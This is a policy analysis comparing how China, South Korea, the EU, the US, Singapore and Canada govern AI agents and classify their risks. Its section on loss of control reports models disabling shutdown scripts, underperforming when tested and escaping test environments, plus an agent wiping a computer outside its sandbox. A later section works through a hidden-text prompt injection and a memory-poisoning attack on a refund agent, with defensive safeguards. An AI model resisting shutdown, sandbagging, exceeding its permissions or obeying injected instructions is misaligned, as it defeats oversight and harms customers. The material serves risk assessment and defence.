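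So far the lower tier seems to have developed faster. On 4 November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a "Self-Discipline Convention" on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the work. Some of the convention's eight measures cover security and user protection. Others cover connecting agents and speeding up their use in industry, so the convention is partly a programme for growth.

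China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written a security guide for deploying and using agents, but the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as practical guidance rather than binding regulation. The Opinions, however, support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Chinese companies have to follow mandatory standards, so these could make part of the upper tier legally binding without a new statute.

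### The Chinese rules that already apply to agents

Many agents in China already must comply with generative AI rules that took effect on 15 August 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023, in translation) cover anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers are responsible for the content as its producers. They must use training data from lawful sources, remove illegal content, correct the model that generated it and report the matter to the authorities. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed filing procedures, according to a report that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) summarised.

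Most consumer agents fall under these Measures because they write text for the public. But the Measures mainly regulate what a service generates, and an agent can do its worst damage through its actions. If an agent deletes a customer's files and then writes a polite, accurate message about it, its provider may have broken other laws but has not obviously broken any duty on content. The Measures also exclude AI that an organisation doesn't offer to the public, so they would cover the benefits office's chatbot but probably not an agent that only caseworkers can use, even if that agent could alter thousands of claims.

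Another rule comes closer to a risk-management duty for agents. Since March 2026, universities, research institutes and companies that do AI research and development have had to set up ethics committees to review that work. Legal 500 lists three categories of work that also need review by outside experts, including highly autonomous decision-making in situations that put safety or health at risk. A hospital agent that adjusts drug doses without asking a doctor would probably qualify. However, the rule is aimed at research and development, so it may not cover a hospital that buys an agent and gives it more freedom than its developer intended.

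The AI companion rules are stricter but leave out most agents. Providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have completed these assessments. The rules expressly exclude customer service, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The maximum fine is trivial for a large platform, but an order to stop the service would cost it far more.

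Chinese regulators enforce their rules. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those whose providers had not completed the required filing. Agents were among the targets, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation*. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm newsletter Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals don't show how many of the products were agents or how severe the penalties were. In an April case, regulators responded to labelling violations on three platforms with inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling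 violations* (2026).

Companies in China can also face claims for damages. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative software, so a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous the software is, the greater the duty of care on developers and providers relative to users. A provider that gave its agent wide freedom and never tested it would therefore have a weak defense. Courts might also use voluntary standards to judge what care was reasonable, which would give those standards some legal weight.

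China may add more rules. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, but Legal 500 notes that no official draft has appeared. The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 creates no new binding obligations, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the Cyberspace Administration published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 and extended it to agents and open-source models. Like version 2.0, it is probably not binding.

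### South Korea's AI Basic Act

China regulates one type of service at a time, whereas South Korea has a single general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act does not ban any use of AI outright. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI and to very large models.

A system is high-impact if it is used in a listed area and could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending, school assessment and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service. A program that sorts a hospital's stationery orders is used in healthcare but is not high-impact, because it could not significantly affect anyone's life, safety or basic rights.

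A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm this. If the system qualifies, the business must draw up and carry out a risk-management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users and arrange for people to supervise the system. It must also keep records showing that it did these things.

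The duty for very large models applies regardless of their use and starts at a total of 10²⁶ calculations in training. Under the enforcement decree, it applies only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses broad and serious risks. Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle and prepare for safety incidents. When the Act launched, the ministry suggested that very few existing systems would fall under either set of duties.

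The fines are even narrower than the duties, applying only to a business that fails to tell users about the AI, fails to appoint a representative in Korea when it has to, or disobeys a government order. If a company never writes a risk-management plan, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the violation, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

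The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that decides who qualifies for housing allowance works in a listed area and could easily affect someone's basic rights. An agent that fills in the form for a caseworker to decide is a less clear case, since the caseworker might catch its mistakes or approve whatever appears on the screen.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and access to public benefits, and also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Lighter transparency duties cover systems such as chatbots, whose users have to know that they are dealing with a machine. For most other systems, the Act imposes only a general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI.

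The provider of a high-risk system has to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. A company selling agents that decide benefits claims, for example, would first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as wrongly refusing a disabled claimant. It would estimate how serious those risks are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as caseworkers approving decisions without reading them. It would then reduce the risks through design, safeguards and training until it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and test the agent against measures and thresholds it had set beforehand. It would repeat the process using information from real use.

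Under the AI Act, as under NIST's framework, the organisation sets its own acceptable level of risk. But under the Act an authority can disagree with the provider's judgement and fine the provider. As a deployer, the benefits office also has to follow the provider's instructions, keep the agent's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

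Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots and agents, have separate duties. They must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

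These duties start at different times. Mills reports that a July 2026 amending law, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

| Start | Duties |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026 |
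| August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU AI Act doesn't name agents, but its definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. That includes practically every agent built on a language model. The duties depend mostly on what the provider intends the agent to do. A chatbot that only explains housing allowance has to identify itself as a machine. An agent that decides claims for the allowance is high-risk. An agent that only checks whether a form is complete may qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but not if it profiles people.

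General-purpose assistants are a difficult case because a user can give them a high-risk job that their provider never intended. The Act partly addresses this by allowing responsibility to shift. If the benefits office buys a general assistant and uses it to decide claims, the office changes the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. This weakens Osmond and Jego's objection that the Act gives no clear way to assign liability when a deployer turns a model into an agent. The objection is stronger when several companies each supply part of an agent, or when the deployer adds a tool but keeps the original purpose. Someone then has to decide whether the change was substantial enough to transfer the duties.

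### Access and export controls in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute that requires companies to manage AI risks. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as licensing in practice.

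US export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. This power gives officials a good deal of influence over companies with customers around the world, though Congress did not design it for checking whether a model is safe.

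Whether this amounts to licensing depends on how the word is defined. The order does not require anyone to apply for permission, and a company can refuse early access without breaking it. But a developer that watched Anthropic withdraw its models might reasonably doubt that it is free to refuse. Lawfare's description seems fair for the few companies with the most advanced models. It doesn't fit the rest of the industry, since a company that builds a claims agent on a model already on sale needs no federal permission to release the agent.

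A formal licensing system would normally have published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), the administration was still withholding information about its AI testing framework early that month. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the government judges a model or whether it treats competitors alike.

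China has also used its power to review foreign investment, which is not specific to AI. Shortly before the agencies issued their Opinions on agents, the review office blocked a foreign acquisition of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo it, as PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes.

Some US states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and according to Merits & Tree, the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July. Both laws can affect developers far outside those states, because few companies would release a separate model for one state.

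### Arguments for binding and voluntary rules

In the preamble to the AI Act, European legislators justify binding rules as protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and argue that a single EU law spares companies a patchwork of national ones. The argument about protection is strongest for people who never chose the system. A claimant who loses an allowance because of an agent's mistake cannot inspect the agent or go to another benefits office, and guidance helps her only if the office follows it. Legal 500 gives a similar reason for China's compulsory ethics reviews, namely that the earlier guidelines had no enforcement mechanism and did not hold institutions accountable.

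Defenders of voluntary rules worry that governments will set legal duties too early. The UK government argued in its 2023 white paper that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation and slow the response to new technology. India's guidelines rely on existing laws for much the same reason. The EU's timetable gives this argument some support. Legislators adopted the high-risk duties in 2024 but postponed them before they applied, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Singapore's IMDA, by contrast, updated its framework for AI agents twice in the first five months.

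A law that prescribes a particular test for agents could be obsolete within a year, but a duty to keep logs and have someone able to stop the agent should last much longer. The EU and South Korea mostly impose general duties like these and leave the details to standards and guidelines. This partly answers the objection about speed, but companies may then struggle to tell whether they comply, and small businesses will find the paperwork harder than large ones.

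The American case also suggests that voluntary rules may not leave companies free to innovate. Anthropic had no federal AI safety statute to comply with in June 2026, yet its two best models were off the market for nearly three weeks. A statute might have meant more work for the company, but it could also have defined the grounds for a withdrawal in advance and given the company a way to contest it.

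## How do the frameworks identify what can go wrong?

Governments help organisations find risks by publishing lists of known risks and recommending methods for working out how a particular system could fail. No list covers every failure, so most organisations need both. China and NIST have mostly written lists, while Singapore's agencies have put more work into methods.

### China's three classes of risk

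China's current list of AI risks is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says regulators may use it as a benchmark.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sorts risks by where they start. *Inherent* risks are weaknesses in the models, algorithms and data, or in the hardware and software they run on. For example, a model may invent facts, or an attacker may have tampered with its training data. *Application* risks come from the way people use or misuse AI, and Version 3.0 adds headings for agents and robots to this category. *Derived* risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

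Version 1.0, from 2024, had only the first two classes, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three to version 1.0, probably because that version already mentioned changes to work and the social order without putting them in a separate class.

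Weapons misuse is an application risk. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes passages of version 2.0 in which TC260 explains that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while they answer. Extremists could use this knowledge and the ability to look up documents to design and make such weapons.

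Open-source models appear mainly among the inherent risks. In version 3.0, TC260 points out that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of an open-source model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety mechanisms and users cannot adjust them.

Loss of control is harder to classify, and TC260 covers it in all three classes. The inherent risks include behaviour that departs from expectations, such as taking system privileges without permission or deceiving evaluators. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The application risks include agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate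 task. The derived risks cover the most extreme case, which version 2.0 described as AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control.

The scattering is partly because AI "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two meanings, one in which a system doesn't work according to the rules or people's wishes and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. A chatbot that ignores its instructions fits only the first if its operator can still switch it off, whereas a model that disables its own shutdown script fits both.

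### How China pairs risks with countermeasures

TC260 groups its technical countermeasures under the same three headings as the risks, so a company with an application risk can look under the matching heading for a response. Version 1.0 included a chart linking each risk to its countermeasures, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer regard this pairing as the core of version 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks.

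The pairs vary in quality. For weapons misuse, TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. Developers can do this, and inspectors can check it. But TC260's description of the risk also covers systems that look up documents, and a model trained on clean data could still retrieve a dangerous document.

For flaws that spread from open-source models into the products built on them, the countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how the flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer understandably find this unsatisfying, since assessing a flaw does not remove it. For loss of control, version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The shutdown cases in version 3.0 show that such a switch has to be somewhere the model cannot reach.

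### NIST's twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's best-known list is in its Generative AI Profile of July 2024.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident false statements, often called hallucinations |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
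| Data privacy | Leaking personal information or working it out from other data |
| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Unfair treatment of groups, and outputs that become too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Relying on a system too much, treating it as human or becoming emotionally entangled with it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading information on a large scale |
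| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying protected works or revealing trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts and data from suppliers that nobody has properly checked |

NIST lists the risks alphabetically, so weapons coming first doesn't mean that NIST ranks them highest. It pairs the risks with just over 200 suggested actions. Each action belongs to a subcategory of the main framework and is labeled with the risk or risks it addresses. A company worried about confabulation can pick out the actions with that label, but it still has to decide which are worth the cost.

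The Profile predates the spread of agents, and most of its risks concern what a system generates. If a benefits agent submits a faulty claim, the office can classify the mistake as confabulation, but that category would not prompt staff to ask whether they can withdraw the claim. The White House's 2025 instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework also bears on at least three of the Profile's twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

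### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST has since released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that concentrates on attacks on agents and the defences against them, according to NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). The draft came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

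The prompt injection hidden in a payslip can be described under these headings. The target is an agent built on a generative model, and the attack happens after release. The attacker wants other claimants' records and can upload documents, but does not need to know how the model works inside, so the office could not stop this attack by keeping the model's design secret. An attack through poisoned training data would be described differently and need different defences, most of them at the company that trained the model.

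The draft's index of attacks on agents lets people refer to each one precisely. This helps because a supplier, a tester and a customer may all say "prompt injection" when some mean an instruction typed by the user and others mean one hidden in a document. A safeguard against one may not stop the other.

### Singapore's sources and outcomes

IMDA starts from the parts of an agent and describes how each can fail. In *planning*, the agent may misread the user's intention, make a plan that cannot work or drift from a good one. With *tools*, it may call a tool that doesn't exist, choose the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong input. Through *protocols*, it may connect to an untrusted server whose code steals the user's data.

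The agent section of China's version 3.0 is very similar, so the two governments seem to agree on how agents can fail. TC260 lists misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, hijacked or poisoned tools, and memory that someone has corrupted or stolen.

IMDA then names five harmful outcomes:

- **Erroneous actions** are mistakes, such as booking a medical appointment for the wrong date.
- **Unauthorised actions** fall outside the agent's permitted scope or authority, for example when it skips an approval that company policy requires.
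- **Biased or unfair actions** include favouring certain groups when hiring or awarding grants.
- **Data breaches** expose sensitive data or alter it wrongly. An attacker may cause them, or the agent may fail to recognise that the data is sensitive.
- **Disruption to connected systems** includes deleting software in live use or flooding another system with requests.

The five outcomes overlap. For example, an agent that deletes a live database without approval has both taken an unauthorised action and disrupted a connected system. The overlap makes the list a poor basis for statistics, but staff can still use it in planning meetings by asking which of the outcomes each component could cause. IMDA also lists risks that arise between agents, such as collusion.

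### GovTech's route from capabilities to risks

GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, has a more systematic method of identifying risks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the agency's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which covers an agent's capabilities as well as its components and the design of the whole system. A capability is a kind of action the agent can carry out by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions.

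They start from capabilities rather than tools because several tools may do the same job, and one tool may do many. An organisation with separate rules for each search tool would have to update them whenever a new tool appeared. Capabilities are also easier for people without technical training to discuss. A finance manager may have no opinion about a software connector but will probably have one about an agent that can spend money.

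Each entry in GovTech's risk register combines three things: the element where the risk starts, the way it fails and the resulting hazard. There are three ways to fail. The agent itself may go wrong, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction. Suppose a shop has an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. Its capability for business transactions would suggest at least three entries:

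- The agent misreads the refund policy and pays a customer who isn't entitled to a refund.
- A fraudster's email tricks the agent into paying.
- The refund tool fails to check for earlier refunds, so the agent pays twice.

A team that had considered only fraud would have two more problems to address. The register also recommends safeguards to reduce the likelihood or impact of each risk.

The method combines each of 20 elements (four components, three aspects of design and 13 capabilities) with three ways to fail and nine types of hazard, which produces 540 combinations. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that many make no sense, and suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register manageable, but it also excludes any danger that nobody has studied yet. An organisation with an unusual agent should probably keep a few plausible risks that lack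 such evidence.

### Threat modelling and taint tracing for a refund agent

The shop can learn from GovTech's register that an outsider might manipulate its agent, but not how. IMDA recommends finding this out through threat modelling, in which an organisation works out specific attacks on its own system and writes each one as a sequence of steps. IMDA refers readers to draft guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency for details.

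Suppose the shop's agent can search the order database, pay refunds of up to £200, add notes to customers' records and send replies. Staff start by drawing a diagram of the system and marking who controls each part. The shop controls the database and the refund tool, but anyone can send an email. Staff then consider what an attacker would want, mainly money and other customers' data.

Next they describe an attack. Someone buys a £15 phone case and emails to say that it arrived broken. Below the complaint, the customer hides a notice in white text on a white background, written as if it came from the shop's finance team. It tells the agent that the policy has changed and that this customer should receive £180 on a new card. The agent reads the hidden text along with the rest of the email and pays.

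Staff can use taint tracing to check the whole system for such routes. Data is "tainted" if an outsider could have influenced it, and staff follow it from its entry point to every place it could do damage. The email is tainted from the start. The agent's model reads it together with the shop's instructions, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence shaped the answer, so staff have to treat everything the model writes afterwards as tainted too. That includes the amount and the card number it sends to the refund tool.

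| Where the tainted data goes | What an attacker could do | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Choose the amount and the card | The tool takes both from the original order and ignores the model's figures |
| Reply to the customer | Obtain another customer's address | The agent can open only orders from the sender's verified account |
| Notes on the customer's record | Plant an instruction for later | The agent can choose only from fixed phrases, such as "reported damage" |

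The agent's notes are the easiest route to overlook. If the agent writes down that this customer never has to provide proof, the note remains after staff delete the email. A month later, the agent treats it as the shop's own information and pays again. Security specialists call this memory poisoning, and IMDA lists it among the common threats to agents.

With the safeguard on the refund tool, a successful attacker gets back £15 on the card that paid for the phone case. The shop might still lose money on cases that were never broken, but it had that problem before it used an agent. Human approval is less dependable than it looks, because if the manager sees only the agent's summary of the complaint, her information is tainted too. She needs the original email and order to make a real check.

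Khoo and colleagues object that threat modelling is highly complex, especially for developers without security training, and that the resulting safeguards rely heavily on human oversight. The first objection is fair, because a large company's agent might have dozens of tools, compared with four for the shop's, and staff have to trace the routes again whenever someone adds one. The second is weaker here, because none of the safeguards in the table needs a person. Both methods have a more basic limit, which is that they are designed to find attacks. They would not reveal that an honest customer may receive £180 because the agent misread the policy, so the shop also needs something like GovTech's list of ways to fail.

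### Learning from tests and incidents

Governments expect tests and incidents to reveal risks that even careful teams miss at the planning stage. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes testing whose content and scenarios change along with the technology. But another official in the article, Wang Zhiwei, concedes that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. India plans a national database of AI incidents, so that it can identify risks from harms that have already happened.

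The European Union's code of practice for developers of the most powerful models includes a search for new risks. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example document drawn from the code, has four main risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to identify any other systemic risks its model poses. This guards against treating the list as complete, but a developer has little commercial reason to search hard for a fifth category because finding one would mean more work.

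### One risk in every scheme

A single case helps show how the schemes differ. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told a Chinese computing conference in 2026 about a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) presents this as evidence that agents can cross boundaries even where isolation measures exist. But the agent could evidently reach the work computer, so the student may have told it to stay in the sandbox without blocking access to anything outside it.

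| Scheme | Where the case belongs |
|---|---|
| China: Framework 3.0 | Behaviour that departs from expectations (inherent), or misuse of identity and permissions (application) |
| NIST: Generative AI Profile | No category of its own; information security and human-AI configuration come closest |
| NIST: draft attack taxonomy | Outside its subject, unless an attacker misled the agent |
| Singapore: IMDA | Planning or tools as the source; an unauthorised action and disruption as the outcomes |
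| Singapore: GovTech | Failure of the agent when running code, with damage to data |
| European Union: code of practice | Loss of control, but only if the model could cause harm on a large scale |

The choice of category affects who has to fix the problem. If the student's university treats the case as unexpected model behavior, it will wait for the developer to train a better model, whereas if it sees a permissions problem, it can cut off the agent's access to work computers the same afternoon. China's framework allows both readings, and the second is more useful given the facts Xu described.

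IMDA defines an unauthorised action by what the agent was allowed to do, which avoids arguments about the cause. This works well if somebody has written the limits down, as the student did at least by naming the sandbox. An agent told only to "sort out the customer's problem" can hardly exceed its authority, however much it refunds, because nobody has set a limit.

### Do different lists reflect different priorities?

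Some of the listed risks support the first impression that China worries about social order and emotional attachment to machines, while Western governments worry about catastrophes. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that AI is upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education and so challenging the traditional social order. Neither NIST's twelve risks nor IMDA's five outcomes include a similar concern. Version 3.0 also lists other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk, which a US government document would be unlikely to do. NIST gives intellectual property and abusive sexual images their own headings.

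Other entries contradict the claim. China's framework and NIST's category of human-AI configuration both cover emotional dependence. Weapons misuse and loss of control, supposedly Western concerns, are prominent in version 2.0 of China's framework. A Chinese government white paper also draws attention to the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. It appears to be the first from the central government to do so explicitly, according to AI Safety in China.

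Much of the remaining difference comes from the intended readers. TC260 writes partly for the state, which can do something about employment. IMDA writes for organisations that deploy agents, and these can't do anything about the birth rate. The EU's code covers only the most powerful models, which is a good reason for it to leave out errors such as wrongly booked appointments.

The rules governments enforce are better evidence of their priorities than the risks their frameworks list. Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. China has since regulated emotional dependence through its AI companion rules, which Zhao notes followed concerns about minors and older adults. NIST's Profile includes the same risk among twelve that an organisation may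 choose to address. China's framework discusses weapons misuse at length, but its instruction to keep weapons data out of training remains voluntary. By contrast, the EU legally requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

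## How do they decide how serious a risk is?

After listing the risks, an organisation still has to decide which one to deal with first and whether to deploy the system at all. NIST leaves that decision to the organisation, Singapore's IMDA gives it factors to weigh, Canada calculates a score, and China is developing a system of grades.

A single case makes them easier to compare. A retailer has an AI agent that reads customer records, pays refunds of up to $500 without approval and emails customers about the result. The retailer wants to know how serious the risks are and whether $500 is a sensible limit.

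### Risk tolerance in the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0) describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to meet its objectives. NIST does not set a level of tolerance, because it considers tolerance specific to each use and expects it to change over time. It also warns against trying to remove every risk, since working on trivial problems would leave staff less time for serious ones.

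Suppose the agent pays 20,000 refunds a month, averaging $60 each, and tests suggest that 1% of them are wrong. The retailer would lose about $12,000 a month. Its managers might accept the loss because the agent saves more than that in wages, or they might find it too high and keep staff in charge of refunds.

Rare events are harder to judge. A fraudster who learned how to trick the agent might obtain 1,000 refunds of $500 overnight. The retailer would lose $500,000, even though no refund exceeded the limit. It also needs to set a tolerance for that loss, but it has no record of past attacks to estimate the odds from.

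NIST says an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying an AI system if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or the risk is catastrophic, and should wait until it can manage the risk before resuming. The retailer's refund agent falls far below that limit, so NIST gives the retailer a procedure to follow but does not assign the agent a risk class.

### Singapore's ten factors

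IMDA tells organisations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits. It lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood.

| | Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain and use | Errors are costly, or critical processes depend on the agent | Handles money, so errors are costly |
| Impact | Sensitive data | The agent sees personal or confidential data, especially if it remembers them between sessions | Reads customer records |
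| Impact | External systems | The agent can leak data to outsiders or overload their systems | Sends emails outside the company |
| Impact | Scope of action | The agent can change data, or has a wide range of tools | Makes payments, but has few tools |
| Impact | Reversibility | Nobody can easily undo what the agent did | A refund is hard to recover and an email impossible to recall |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Decides alone up to $500 |
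| Likelihood | Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs careful analysis | Has to interpret a refund policy |
| Likelihood | External systems | Outsiders can put material in front of the agent | Exposed if it reads customers' messages |
| Likelihood | Third-party provision | The organisation cannot see into or control a supplier's agent | Depends on who built it |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents interact, or the system has feedback loops | Low, as there is only one agent |

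External systems appear on both sides because, through them, the agent can send a customer's address to the wrong person and an outsider can send the agent a hidden instruction.

IMDA doesn't score or rank the factors, so the retailer cannot add them up to get a risk class, but it can use them to compare designs. If the agent could see only the relevant order instead of the whole customer record, the risk would be lower on the sensitive-data factor and unchanged on the others. IMDA is less helpful on the refund limit. It describes a level of human involvement at which an agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a predefined amount, but leaves the organisation to set that amount.

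### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

In IMDA's case study, the company Dayos sorted each type of internal IT request into one of three tiers, based on scores for severity, reversibility and ease of human review.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Handle the request alone once the user confirms its proposal; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
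| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releasing software into live use, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos classified actions rather than the agent as a whole, so the same agent can act on its own with passwords but not with security settings. The retailer could similarly let its agent issue refunds of up to $50 on its own, require staff approval for larger refunds up to $500, and bar it from handling requests to send a refund to a different card.

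Dayos probably underrated the risk of some of its Tier 1 requests. Staff can reverse a password reset, but if an impostor requested it, they cannot undo the copying of any data from the account in the meantime. The user's confirmation would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming, and the audit would come too late. The distinction between access requests in Tier 1 and permission changes in Tier 3 also looks unclear, because granting access normally means changing someone's permissions. Companies that copy the method should therefore check whether they can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

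### Canada's score and four levels

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points in total. The largest shares go to data (55 points) and to the impact on people and the environment (52). The rest go to the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

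Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, for instance by consulting those affected, checking the data or arranging appeals. The department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of these points. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

| Level | Impact | Percentage | Points, with percentages rounded |
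|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | 0–43 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 86–127 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 128–169 |

Suppose the benefits office from earlier sections is a federal department and its claims agent scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum. That puts the agent in Level III. If the office has also earned 62 of the 77 points for mitigation (80.5%), it deducts 15% from the risk score, leaving 76.5 points. That is 45% of the maximum, so the agent drops to Level II. If the office had earned 61 points for mitigation (79.2%), the agent would stay in Level III.

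That one point matters because the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. From Level III upwards, a human must make the final decision. By contrast, a Level I tool for managing the employment insurance workload scored 30 points for risk and required neither peer review nor public notice, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

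Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. They publish the final results and must update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A system stays at its assessed level even after the department adopts the safeguards that level requires, unless a new assessment with the updated facts lowers it.

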